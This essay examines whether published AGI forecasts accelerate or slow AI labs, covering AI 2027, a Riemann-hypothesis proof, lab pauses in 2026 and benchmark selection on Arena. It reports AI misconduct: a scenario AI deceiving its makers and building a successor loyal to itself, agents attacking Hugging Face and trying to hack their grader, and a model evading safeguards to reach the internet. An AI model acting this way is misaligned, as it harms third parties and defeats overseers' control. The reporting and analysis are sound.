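As its leading recommendation in November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies and the highest priority for supplies under defense rules. Aschenbrenner had described something similar five months earlier, so the commissioners may have got the idea from him.

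However, the recommendation gives no date for AGI and names no forecaster. The case for a link rests on timing and on the shared comparison with the Manhattan Project, which Americans often use when calling for a crash program. President Trump's November 2025 order on using AI for science makes the same comparison. The commissioners' job is to study competition with China, and they could have reached their conclusion without reading Aschenbrenner. Better evidence would be a commissioner's own account, or a draft that changed after June 2024. Even that would show only that a forecast had influenced a recommendation. Because the commission can only advise, there would still need to be evidence that the recommendation affected a lab.

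Companies' plans may have influenced public forecasts, rather than the reverse. The press reported in March 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion data center, and Aschenbrenner used such plans as evidence for his forecast. A later announcement of huge data centers therefore can't count as a response to his essays unless the company changed its plans after the essays came out.

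### How much the testimony proves

Most of this testimony is about the idea of AGI and contains little about dates. Altman credited Yudkowsky with arousing interest, helping with funding and influencing a decision, none of which requires a dated forecast. Yudkowsky has published few of those. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* notes that he doesn't offer many numbers, and mentions a not entirely serious bet he made at even odds on 2030. If Altman is right that Yudkowsky did the most to accelerate AGI, Yudkowsky did it mainly by arguing that AGI was possible and dangerous.

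Even Legg took the trends from Kurzweil and worked out the date himself. Kurzweil recalled in *Ray Kurzweil*, an interview with Fridman, that his book gave the date as 2029. Legg might well have reached the same conclusion from the same graphs if the book had given no date. Founders also don't always need a date that is close. Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil ran Epoch AI, a research group that forecasts AI progress, and left to start Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. At the time, they were telling interviewers that AGI was about 30 years away, as in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

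In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder with about $20 billion, wrote a long report on when "transformative" AI would arrive. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked readers not to share the report widely in a "low-bandwidth way", such as by posting its main graphs on Twitter. Her stated reasons were that the report might contain errors and that its conclusions weren't yet Open Philanthropy's official view, not that its dates might make labs hurry. She posted the whole draft on a public forum, where more than a hundred later posts and comments link to it.

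Her dates were also late. The report gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, and Astral Codex Ten expected it to affect millions of dollars in funding. Yudkowsky thinks the effect was bad, and for the opposite reason to the one Altman's remark would suggest. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he says he believes that mistaken forecasts, which put AGI some 30 years away, controlled funding and crowded out saner views, and he asks readers to correct him. If he is right, a public forecast did affect funding, by persuading a rich funder that there was less need to rush.

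Altman and Legg also have an interest in how this question is answered. Two months before Altman's post, Yudkowsky had more or less blamed him and his peers for the coming end of humanity, and Smoking Robot took the post as a reply to that. Telling a critic that he caused the thing he fears is an effective retort, and it spreads the responsibility. Legg has the opposite incentive. He says he worried about AGI's dangers long before he helped found DeepMind, so he would rather not have made them arrive sooner. He conceded to Patel that DeepMind had accelerated AI, "maybe" by "a bit", but thought much of the progress would have happened soon anyway. I would trust Legg's 2009 post more than either man's later recollections, because he wrote it before he had a company to defend.

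 His post can't be a story made up afterward, though it records only what he believed and not what DeepMind changed.

Nobody knows what would have happened without the forecasts. Legg told Patel that he found it very hard to reason about the counterfactuals. DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, changed some people's minds about AI. ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures that DeepMind had no part in, also changed minds and brought investment into the field. Legg added that researchers about to publish an idea often find somebody else publishing similar results. Other people besides Kurzweil were extrapolating from faster computers around 2000, so another book could have had the same effect on Legg or on someone else.

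People may also build AGI for reasons unrelated to forecasts. In a conversation about Hassabis, Mounk cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's remark that the thrill of discovery is impossible to resist, even for people who are very worried about where it will lead. A scientist with that motive would want to work on AGI whether the published forecast was 2030 or 2060, as long as there was interesting work to do now.

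Legg's forecast hardly changed after he founded DeepMind. He left it unchanged in 2011, and in 2023 he told Patel there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He has since given the same odds for "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. If he thought DeepMind was bringing AGI forward by many years, he should have moved the date earlier, unless he had assumed from the start that someone would found such a company.

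The size of the effect depends on how much longer AGI would take without DeepMind, multiplied by the chance that nobody would have founded DeepMind or anything like it without Kurzweil's book. Both numbers are unknown. If the delay is two years and the chance was one in four, the book brought AGI forward by six months on average. If the chance was one in twenty, the average falls to about five weeks. Altman's and Legg's recollections are compatible with both figures.

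## The view that forecasts only follow what labs do

Legg might have made the same forecast without Kurzweil's book, since anyone could see that computers were getting faster. The case that forecasts only follow progress is stronger for today's labs, because they have private test results that forecasters see late or never.

For example, Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it on April 7. On April 2, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave new dates for AI milestones, but the newest Anthropic model in its data was the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic employees who read the update could have seen that it left out a model their company had been using for five weeks.

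Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, had a similar experience. She now works at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. On January 14 she predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed about half the time at 24-hour software tasks, up from about five hours. By early March METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, though this was very rough, with a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 within weeks of her prediction, so the company probably had a good idea of the model's abilities when she made it.

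Labs also have strong reasons to hurry whatever the forecasts are, because getting a better model soon helps protect their sales. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning money at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release, and the AI Futures Project reports that the company's total revenue had been growing tenfold each year.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Public forecasters were recently off by about nine years on when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and it determines how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. It was the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics and carried a million-dollar prize. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. He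 released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, Rubinstein (2026) reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that four separate checks had found no errors.

Just before the announcement, Metaculus forecasters expected a solution to the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035, and as recently as July they had expected it in the 2040s, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050 only a month earlier. A panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include Riemann, by the end of the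 year. Prediction markets also gave Riemann low odds, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

People were less wrong than some of these numbers suggest. Many Metaculus users rarely update their entries, so Mowshowitz thinks their real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, though not close to 2026. Metaculus gives recent entries extra weight, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. An even later date, December 2059, comes from a different Metaculus question that only 21 people had answered by November 2025. In June 2026, Kalshi traders put the chance of another Millennium Prize being awarded at 3% before 2027 and 13% before 2028, according to Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* But the contract pays only when the Clay Mathematics Institute officially announces an award, which can be years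 after the proof, so a trader who expected a proof in November could still have sensibly bet against an award in 2026.

The forecasters were at least moving in the right direction. Their median came forward by five years or more between July and November, and labs gave them good reasons to move it. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had shown that at least 67.2% of the function's relevant zeros are where Riemann predicted, up from 41.6%. OpenAI solved another Millennium problem, Navier–Stokes, in September, and on October 6 it released more than 700 results at once, including one that fed into Alpöge's proof. All of these events came from labs, though two readings of the median aren't enough to tell which of them persuaded people.

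The proof was finished in private on November 16, according to Alpöge's timeline, so for four days at least one person at Anthropic knew the answer while the Metaculus forecast was still about 2035. Anthropic's own model was no help to outsiders either. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. He writes that the forecast's biggest mistake was leaving out the possibility that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

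A forecast of 2035 can't have brought the proof forward to 2026. If labs do drift toward published dates, this forecast should have delayed it. Suppose a lab reaches a milestone at a weighted average of the published date and *T₀*, the date it would have reached the milestone without the forecast. If the published date of 2035 had a weight of one quarter, *T₀* would have to be early 2024 for the average to be November 2026, and the models of early 2024 were nowhere near good enough. With a weight of one tenth, *T₀* would be around the start of 2026, which is also hard to believe because Anthropic's model tried and failed that summer. So the published date had very little influence here, at least if that influence works anything like averaging.

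The case is weaker evidence that labs can predict progress years ahead. In August Anthropic knew that its model had failed, and it presented the failure as what readers would expect. Alpöge wrote that Claude's progress near the end left him "in awe". The company's advantage over Metaculus may have been only a few weeks, enough to make an outside forecast useless for deciding what to do next month. A board deciding whether to build a data center for 2030 has no test results from 2030, so an outside forecast could be more useful to it.

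### What traders did next

The proof immediately changed forecasts about other problems. The most famous one still open is P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Patrick McKenzie, a writer on finance and technology, noticed that the odds of it being resolved before 2028 had risen from 5% to more than 50% in a week on Kalshi, a real-money prediction market.

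Mowshowitz thinks 5% had been too low, but that traders then overreacted by putting the chance of a verified answer by the end of 2026 at 16% with 37 days left. He also found the odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low given the odds for 2028.

Here the forecast clearly followed the lab's work, because a lab announced a result and the price jumped within days. Traders had learned that AI could solve a problem about as famous as P versus NP, which people at Anthropic already knew, but they had learned nothing new about P versus NP itself.

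### A problem can attract a lab without a date

After the announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was "the single challenge most often named in advance as a ..." of dangerously advanced AI. He was answering people who suspect that AI solves whichever famous problems turn out to be easy. He argued that this suspicion couldn't apply to the Riemann proof because people had singled out the problem beforehand.

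His remark is also a problem for the view that forecasts only follow what labs do. A forecast consists of a milestone and a date, and a lab could take up the milestone while ignoring the date. People had been connecting the Riemann hypothesis with powerful AI for years. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagines an AI that turns the solar system into a computer to prove it. In 2024 the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that an AI able to prove it "is not one I'd want to meet". That September the AI critic Gary Marcus scolded an OpenAI employee for suggesting that AI might solve it, a suggestion that, according to Häggström, Marcus called misleading.

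At least one person at a lab described the Riemann hypothesis as an ambition two years before the proof, and by August 2026 someone at Anthropic had told Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Forecasters expected neither attempt to succeed soon. A named problem can evidently attract effort even when its published forecast date is wrong by a decade.

Forecasting sites deserve little of the credit for that, because the Riemann hypothesis was famous long before Metaculus existed. Alpöge called it "a principal guiding light" and had been imagining a proof since he was a student. Naming it as a warning sign may have made it more tempting to AI companies, but nobody at Anthropic has given that as a reason. A milestone that forecasters invented, such as Metaculus's list of tests for "weakly general" AI, would be a better test of whether forecasts influence labs, because a lab that aimed at exactly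 that list could hardly have got the idea from anyone else.

### How the dates of *AI 2027*'s authors moved

People at the labs knew about *AI 2027*, since its authors gave a talk at OpenAI. The authors moved their forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, so if labs follow public dates, they had a chance to follow these in both directions.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the AGI forecasts of Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. Each date in the table is a median, meaning the forecaster sees a 50% chance of AGI by then. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. The title of the *AI 2027* scenario refers to the single most likely year, but their medians were later from the start, partly because a market crash or a war over Taiwan could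 cause delays.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Their models, plus doubts about those models |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and signs that AI tools slowed programmers down. Kokotajlo: a talk with another researcher |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events slower than the scenario. Lifland: early results from a new model |
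| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model, with adjustments |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress by newly released AI models |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across authors) | Same | METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace |

Labs did not slow down when the forecast dates moved later. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its planned capital spending for 2025 from about $75 billion to $85 billion in July and to more than $90 billion in October, while both men were pushing their dates back. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released major models in the last two months of the year, and Anthropic followed Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 only two and a half months later. Nothing in the public record suggests that the labs would have spent more if the dates had not changed, though they might have.

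The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier after developments at the labs. In April 2026 it cited METR's results for newly released models, Claude Code's sales and the confidence of researchers at AI companies, who kept telling the forecasters that automated AI research was coming soon. The forecasters didn't give the researchers' opinions much weight. In August they moved the dates slightly earlier again. By then they preferred to forecast from how much AI speeds up programmers inside the labs. Anthropic's employee surveys had put that speed-up at 1.25 times in September 2025 and 4 times in April 2026. The forecasters suspect that employees overestimate it, but they still used the trend.

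The largest forecast revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now expect an AI in 2027 that would let a company replace all its human researchers, assuming that nobody deliberately slows down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of that happening before 2029 at 50%.

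The forecast dates therefore changed in response to information from inside a lab, and only after a delay. But labs don't see each other's internal results, so information that is old at Anthropic may be new at Google. A forecast based on one lab's progress could still influence another lab.

*AI 2027* also allows a cruder check, since progress should have roughly kept up with its schedule if labs had adopted it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In November, by contrast, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Labs evidently weren't keeping to the timetable, although progress might have been slower still if nobody had published it.

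### A forecast with no news in it

If a lab changed its plans after a forecast that contained no new technical information, that would be strong evidence against the view that forecasts only follow what labs do. Faster progress couldn't explain both the forecast and the change of plan, because the forecast would reflect no new progress.

Forecasts sometimes change without any change in AI. Lifland moved his median back two years in July 2025 partly because his team had corrected its forecasting model. Around the start of 2026, the Guardian and other newspapers made the delay look larger than it was by comparing the forecasters' old most likely year with newer figures of a different kind. A lab that postponed a training run because of those headlines would have been reacting to a badly reported forecast rather than to any change in AI.

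The jump in the P versus NP market is harder to interpret. If a lab now assigns a team to the problem, its managers may be responding to the market price or simply to Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. No lab has published plans or a manager's account that would show whether it responded to the market or to the revisions to *AI 2027*'s dates, so a small response to either could have gone unnoticed.

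## The view that publishing forecasts slows the race

Labs seldom explain publicly why they speed up, but in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed part of their work and gave reasons. People who think forecasts can slow the race hope for this kind of response. Merton's "suicidal prophecy" could accidentally prevent what it predicts, but someone who issues a warning wants to prevent it.

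An author whose forecast slows the race ends up with a worse forecasting record. If a scenario has AI escaping human control in 2027, and labs are alarmed enough to slow down and no escape happens that year, critics can say there was never any danger. A forecaster can guard against this by making the forecast conditional, as the AI Futures Project did in November when it gave dates that assumed nobody would deliberately slow down. A slowdown wouldn't refute that forecast, but it would prevent anyone from finding out whether it was right.

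### What *AI 2027* was for, and how the vice president read it

Some writers mix prediction with recommendation, hoping to make the prediction come true. *AI 2027* denies doing this in footnote 4, saying "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass".

"AI 2027" follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI system Agent-4 does most of the company's research by the autumn of 2027. Staff find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it, knowing that a Chinese competitor is only months behind. The story then splits into two endings.

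In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to people. The successor wins the government's trust, makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and rebuilds from an older model whose reasoning people can read. Humans keep control, but a very small group holds most of it.

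The two endings of *AI 2027* make sense as a warning because they give readers a decision that could go either way. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", since people who are sure they will lose have no reason to try. But the slowdown ending combines restraint with an effort to stay ahead of China. The president uses emergency powers to take most of the computing power of OpenBrain's American competitors and sell it to OpenBrain, which helps the United States keep its lead while it fixes its AI. A reader could conclude from this ending that the country needs one enormous AI project, though the authors said they didn't endorse many of the choices in it.

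JD Vance, the US vice president, read the scenario within weeks. In May 2025, Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too, which could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Vance's answer disappointed some people who wanted the scenario to make a pause respectable, because he immediately raised the arms race. Others were impressed that a vice president would discuss a pause at all, since Washington had treated most new technologies as a contest with China for a decade. Both reactions seem fair. Vance already worried about China before he read *AI 2027*, so his worry can't be counted as an effect of the scenario, and being willing to say "I don't know" in an interview does not amount to a policy.

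### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI's reasons were mostly things that had already happened. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for new safeguards: that attack, and preliminary test evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. OpenAI had set that threshold in advance, so reaching it mattered regardless of when anyone had forecast it would happen.

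OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that a model had got around security safeguards and accessed the internet without permission. The public learned of the pause in late September, within hours of OpenAI disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. OpenAI would not resume until it was confident in "additional safeguards", Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The company also said it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

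A few days later OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behavior. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The proposal depends on expecting superintelligence, which nobody has built, but the limits would not depend on a date. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and that OpenAI suggests measuring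 capability by how well a model predicts text. The proposal didn't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. Altman and Brockman also said that September's pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

### Why Anthropic delayed its next model

Forecasting plays a larger part in Amodei's argument. In September 2026, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them.

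Amodei acknowledged that the incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm, more capable and no better behaved, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast made the attack a reason for every lab to slow down, rather than just an embarrassing failure at a competitor.

This is the closest thing in the public record to a forecast slowing a lab, but Amodei made the forecast himself. He had access to Anthropic's unreleased models and made the forecast in the same essay that asked for restraint, so this case doesn't show that something an outsider published changed his mind.

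Amodei also explained why earlier warnings, such as a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, hadn't persuaded him. He thinks a slowdown made little sense then, because the models were too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive anyone effectively, and researchers would have had nothing useful to study in the extra time. If other lab leaders think like this, a forecast of danger five years away won't slow them down now, even if they believe it.

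In November, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from that month to January. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said the delay was not a response to any incident, and he does not mention a forecast in the passage. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead.

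Anthropic may have had other motives for the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that people in AI safety, once the company's closest allies, had been criticizing it more and more. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company had gone public eleven days earlier and that its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading doesn't prove that investors like delays, but it suggests that this one cost Anthropic little. A commenter on the forum where StanislavKrym posted wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical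 employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects, which counts against that suspicion.

The timing doesn't show whether outside forecasts contributed to the delay. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier in November because of METR's finding about Anthropic's pace, and Anthropic had given METR the data. If the finding also alarmed Anthropic's managers, the earlier forecast dates and the delay had a common cause, and the company could have acted without looking at the forecast.

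Whatever its cause, the delay may not have slowed progress much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. On that estimate, postponing pretraining by two to three weeks delays those capabilities by one day. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect, and his group wants a much longer pause, so it has little reason to overstate what a short one achieves.

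Another of Anthropic's promises, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, has a larger effect in the same model. If that rule stayed in force throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

### The same forecast as a reason to hurry

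In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic used the term for systems that could match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work on their own for days or weeks. The government had asked for advice on a national AI plan, and Anthropic used the date to argue that its advice was urgent.

Anthropic used one forecast date to support both safety measures and requests that could speed up AI development. It wanted the government to test models for national security risks and help labs protect their models from theft. It also wanted tighter controls on selling advanced chips abroad, quicker adoption of AI by government agencies, and 50 gigawatts of new electricity for the AI industry by 2027, about the output of fifty large nuclear reactors. With more power, labs could train bigger models sooner.

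The White House called the plan it published that July *Winning the Race*. More than 10,000 people and organizations had sent comments, many with similar requests, so the title and the plan's support for data centers don't show that Anthropic's forecast persuaded anyone.

Amodei was still making both arguments when he announced the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. In the next sentence he says slowing down is necessary. The two positions are consistent if there is a speed that is slow enough for safety and fast enough to beat China, but someone who thinks China is close behind can accept his forecast and reject the slowdown. President Trump did something like that in September, although he also thinks the fears are overblown. He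 agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI's dangers, then told reporters that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports.

A call to slow down can also serve the lab that makes it. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to go slower. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would help the leader keep its place. Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies were behind, both responded favorably, which is a little surprising if the proposal mainly helped Anthropic, though responding favorably didn't commit them to anything.

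### Date, danger and advice

Forecasts that give the same date can have opposite effects on labs, because most also describe the danger and give advice.

| Forecast | Date | Main danger | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | AGI by 2027 | China takes the lead | Prepare for a national AGI project |
| Anthropic's submission, March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Misuse, and rival states getting ahead | More power, chip controls, government testing |
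| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 2027 | AI deceives its makers and takes over | None in the scenario |
| Amodei's September 2026 essay | Within 6 to 12 months | Swarms of agents take over the internet | Slow down, admit outside evaluators, coordinate |

The first three dates are almost the same, so they can't explain why Aschenbrenner's readers saw a call to race while many readers of *AI 2027* saw a warning. A near date makes whatever the reader already fears more urgent. If AGI is two years away, someone afraid of China will want to go faster, while someone afraid of the AI itself will want to slow down. *AI 2027* describes both dangers in detail, and Vance focused on China.

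Readers can miss a forecaster's advice even more easily than the warning. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, has since argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would restart development, but as slowly as the United States could without losing. A manager who remembers only "2027" from the scenario will take none of this into account, and might use the year to argue for a larger budget.

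### Whether governments need the warning anyway

Forecasters accused of encouraging a race can fairly reply that governments can't prepare for something nobody has told them to expect. Governments also need a long time to prepare. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. By contrast, he writes, AI models went in four years from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading labs.

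The reply can be right even if forecasts do speed labs up. Suppose that without a forecast, a lab would reach a dangerous capability in June 2028 and the government would start preparing in January 2028, five months earlier. Now suppose that someone publishes a forecast in January 2026, the lab hurries and reaches the capability in December 2027, and the government starts preparing immediately. The capability arrives six months sooner, but the government has 23 months to prepare instead of five.

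The gain disappears if officials read the forecast and wait, and there are signs that they did. Anthropic gave the White House its forecast date in March 2025. The agreement with China to share information on AI dangers came a year and a half later, after agents had attacked Hugging Face and other companies had disclosed incidents of their own. It is only a guess, but officials who had read the forecasts may have understood sooner what those incidents meant, as Amodei did.

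## Whether labs aim at the tests on which forecasts are settled

To make a forecast come true, a lab would often need only a better test score. Many AI forecasts depend on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, because people can agree on a score more easily than on whether a machine is intelligent. For example, Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, has a question called *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*. It resolves to the highest score anyone reports by the end of 2026 on a set of research-level mathematics problems. Labs run such tests themselves and choose which results to publish, so they can change the outcome whether or not they know about the forecast.

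Labs work to raise their scores on particular tests, and the evidence for this is much better than the evidence that anyone followed the dates in *AI 2027*. It is harder to tell how much of an increase in score reflects greater ability, and whether a lab tries harder on a test because people are forecasting the result.

### Goodhart's law

In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control something. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) applies the popular version to AI: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

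A model's score on a mathematics test is some evidence of its usefulness in research as long as the skills that earn a high score also help elsewhere. If a lab trains the model for the test, it strengthens whatever earns points, including tricks that help nowhere else, so the score rises faster than the usefulness. The score may still carry some information, so the common wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" when it becomes a target, is a little strong.

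A lab can aim at a test in several ways. It can enter many trial versions of a model and publish the one that happened to score best, or run the test under several conditions and report only the best result. It can also train on tasks that resemble the test. Test questions can also get into the training data, by accident or on purpose, which researchers call *contamination*.

Developers can check for contamination fairly thoroughly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 questions from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates, and reworded versions of the same task. A check like this finds copied questions, but it doesn't rule out many new exercises that teach exactly the skill a benchmark measures, which most developers would call ordinary training.

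### Meta's 27 trial versions

Singh and colleagues studied how labs used Arena's policy of letting them test unreleased models under false names. They combined records of about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025, and collected another sample to identify the anonymous models.

From January to March 2025, the researchers found 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta was about to release Llama 4, and all 27 of its versions were on the site in March. Another 16 Meta models on Arena's separate image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. They found no private models from university labs.

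Some labs had probably been doing this for longer. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and a different Google model retook first place the next day. A new model takes more than a day to develop, so Google must have had another version ready.

The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and that they began investigating after noticing that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models to voters less often than its competitors' models. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* doesn't dispute the count of Meta's versions. It says that any developer may test as many versions as Arena has room for, that the rules had been public since March 2024, and that big labs submit more models because they build more. Arena also says it helped Cohere test nine models before release in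 the first months of 2025.

### What choosing the best of 27 is worth

Even if Meta's 27 versions had all been equally good, their Arena scores would have differed, because a score depends on which visitors happened to vote and what they asked. If Meta had then published only the highest score, it would have been the score of a version that ranked first by luck.

If the noise follows a bell curve, the luckiest of 27 versions lands an average of 2.0 standard deviations above the middle. The average is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty, so most of the advantage comes from the first few versions.

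This can be converted into Arena points by treating each vote between evenly matched models as a coin toss. After *n* votes, a model's share of wins has a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. Near 50%, one Elo point changes the expected share by about 0.00144, so the score has a standard deviation of about 347/√*n* points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. The best of 27 equal versions should therefore score about 22 points too high after 1,000 votes, or 13 after 3,000. In November 2026, first and second place on Arena were 11 points apart.

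Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from their simulations, but their figures are inconsistent. Their summary gives about 100 points for testing 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points for testing 20. LMArena objects that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores, and the objection looks right. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions would require the scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, six times the noise from 1,000 votes. LMArena's own estimate is a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The coin-toss formula gives 14 points, but it leaves out tied votes, which would lower the result.

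The researchers also tried it on the real leaderboard in March 2025, entering the same Cohere model twice without telling LMArena. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the scores are consistent with two identical models. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a lab that can choose between two scores that differ only by luck will choose the higher one.

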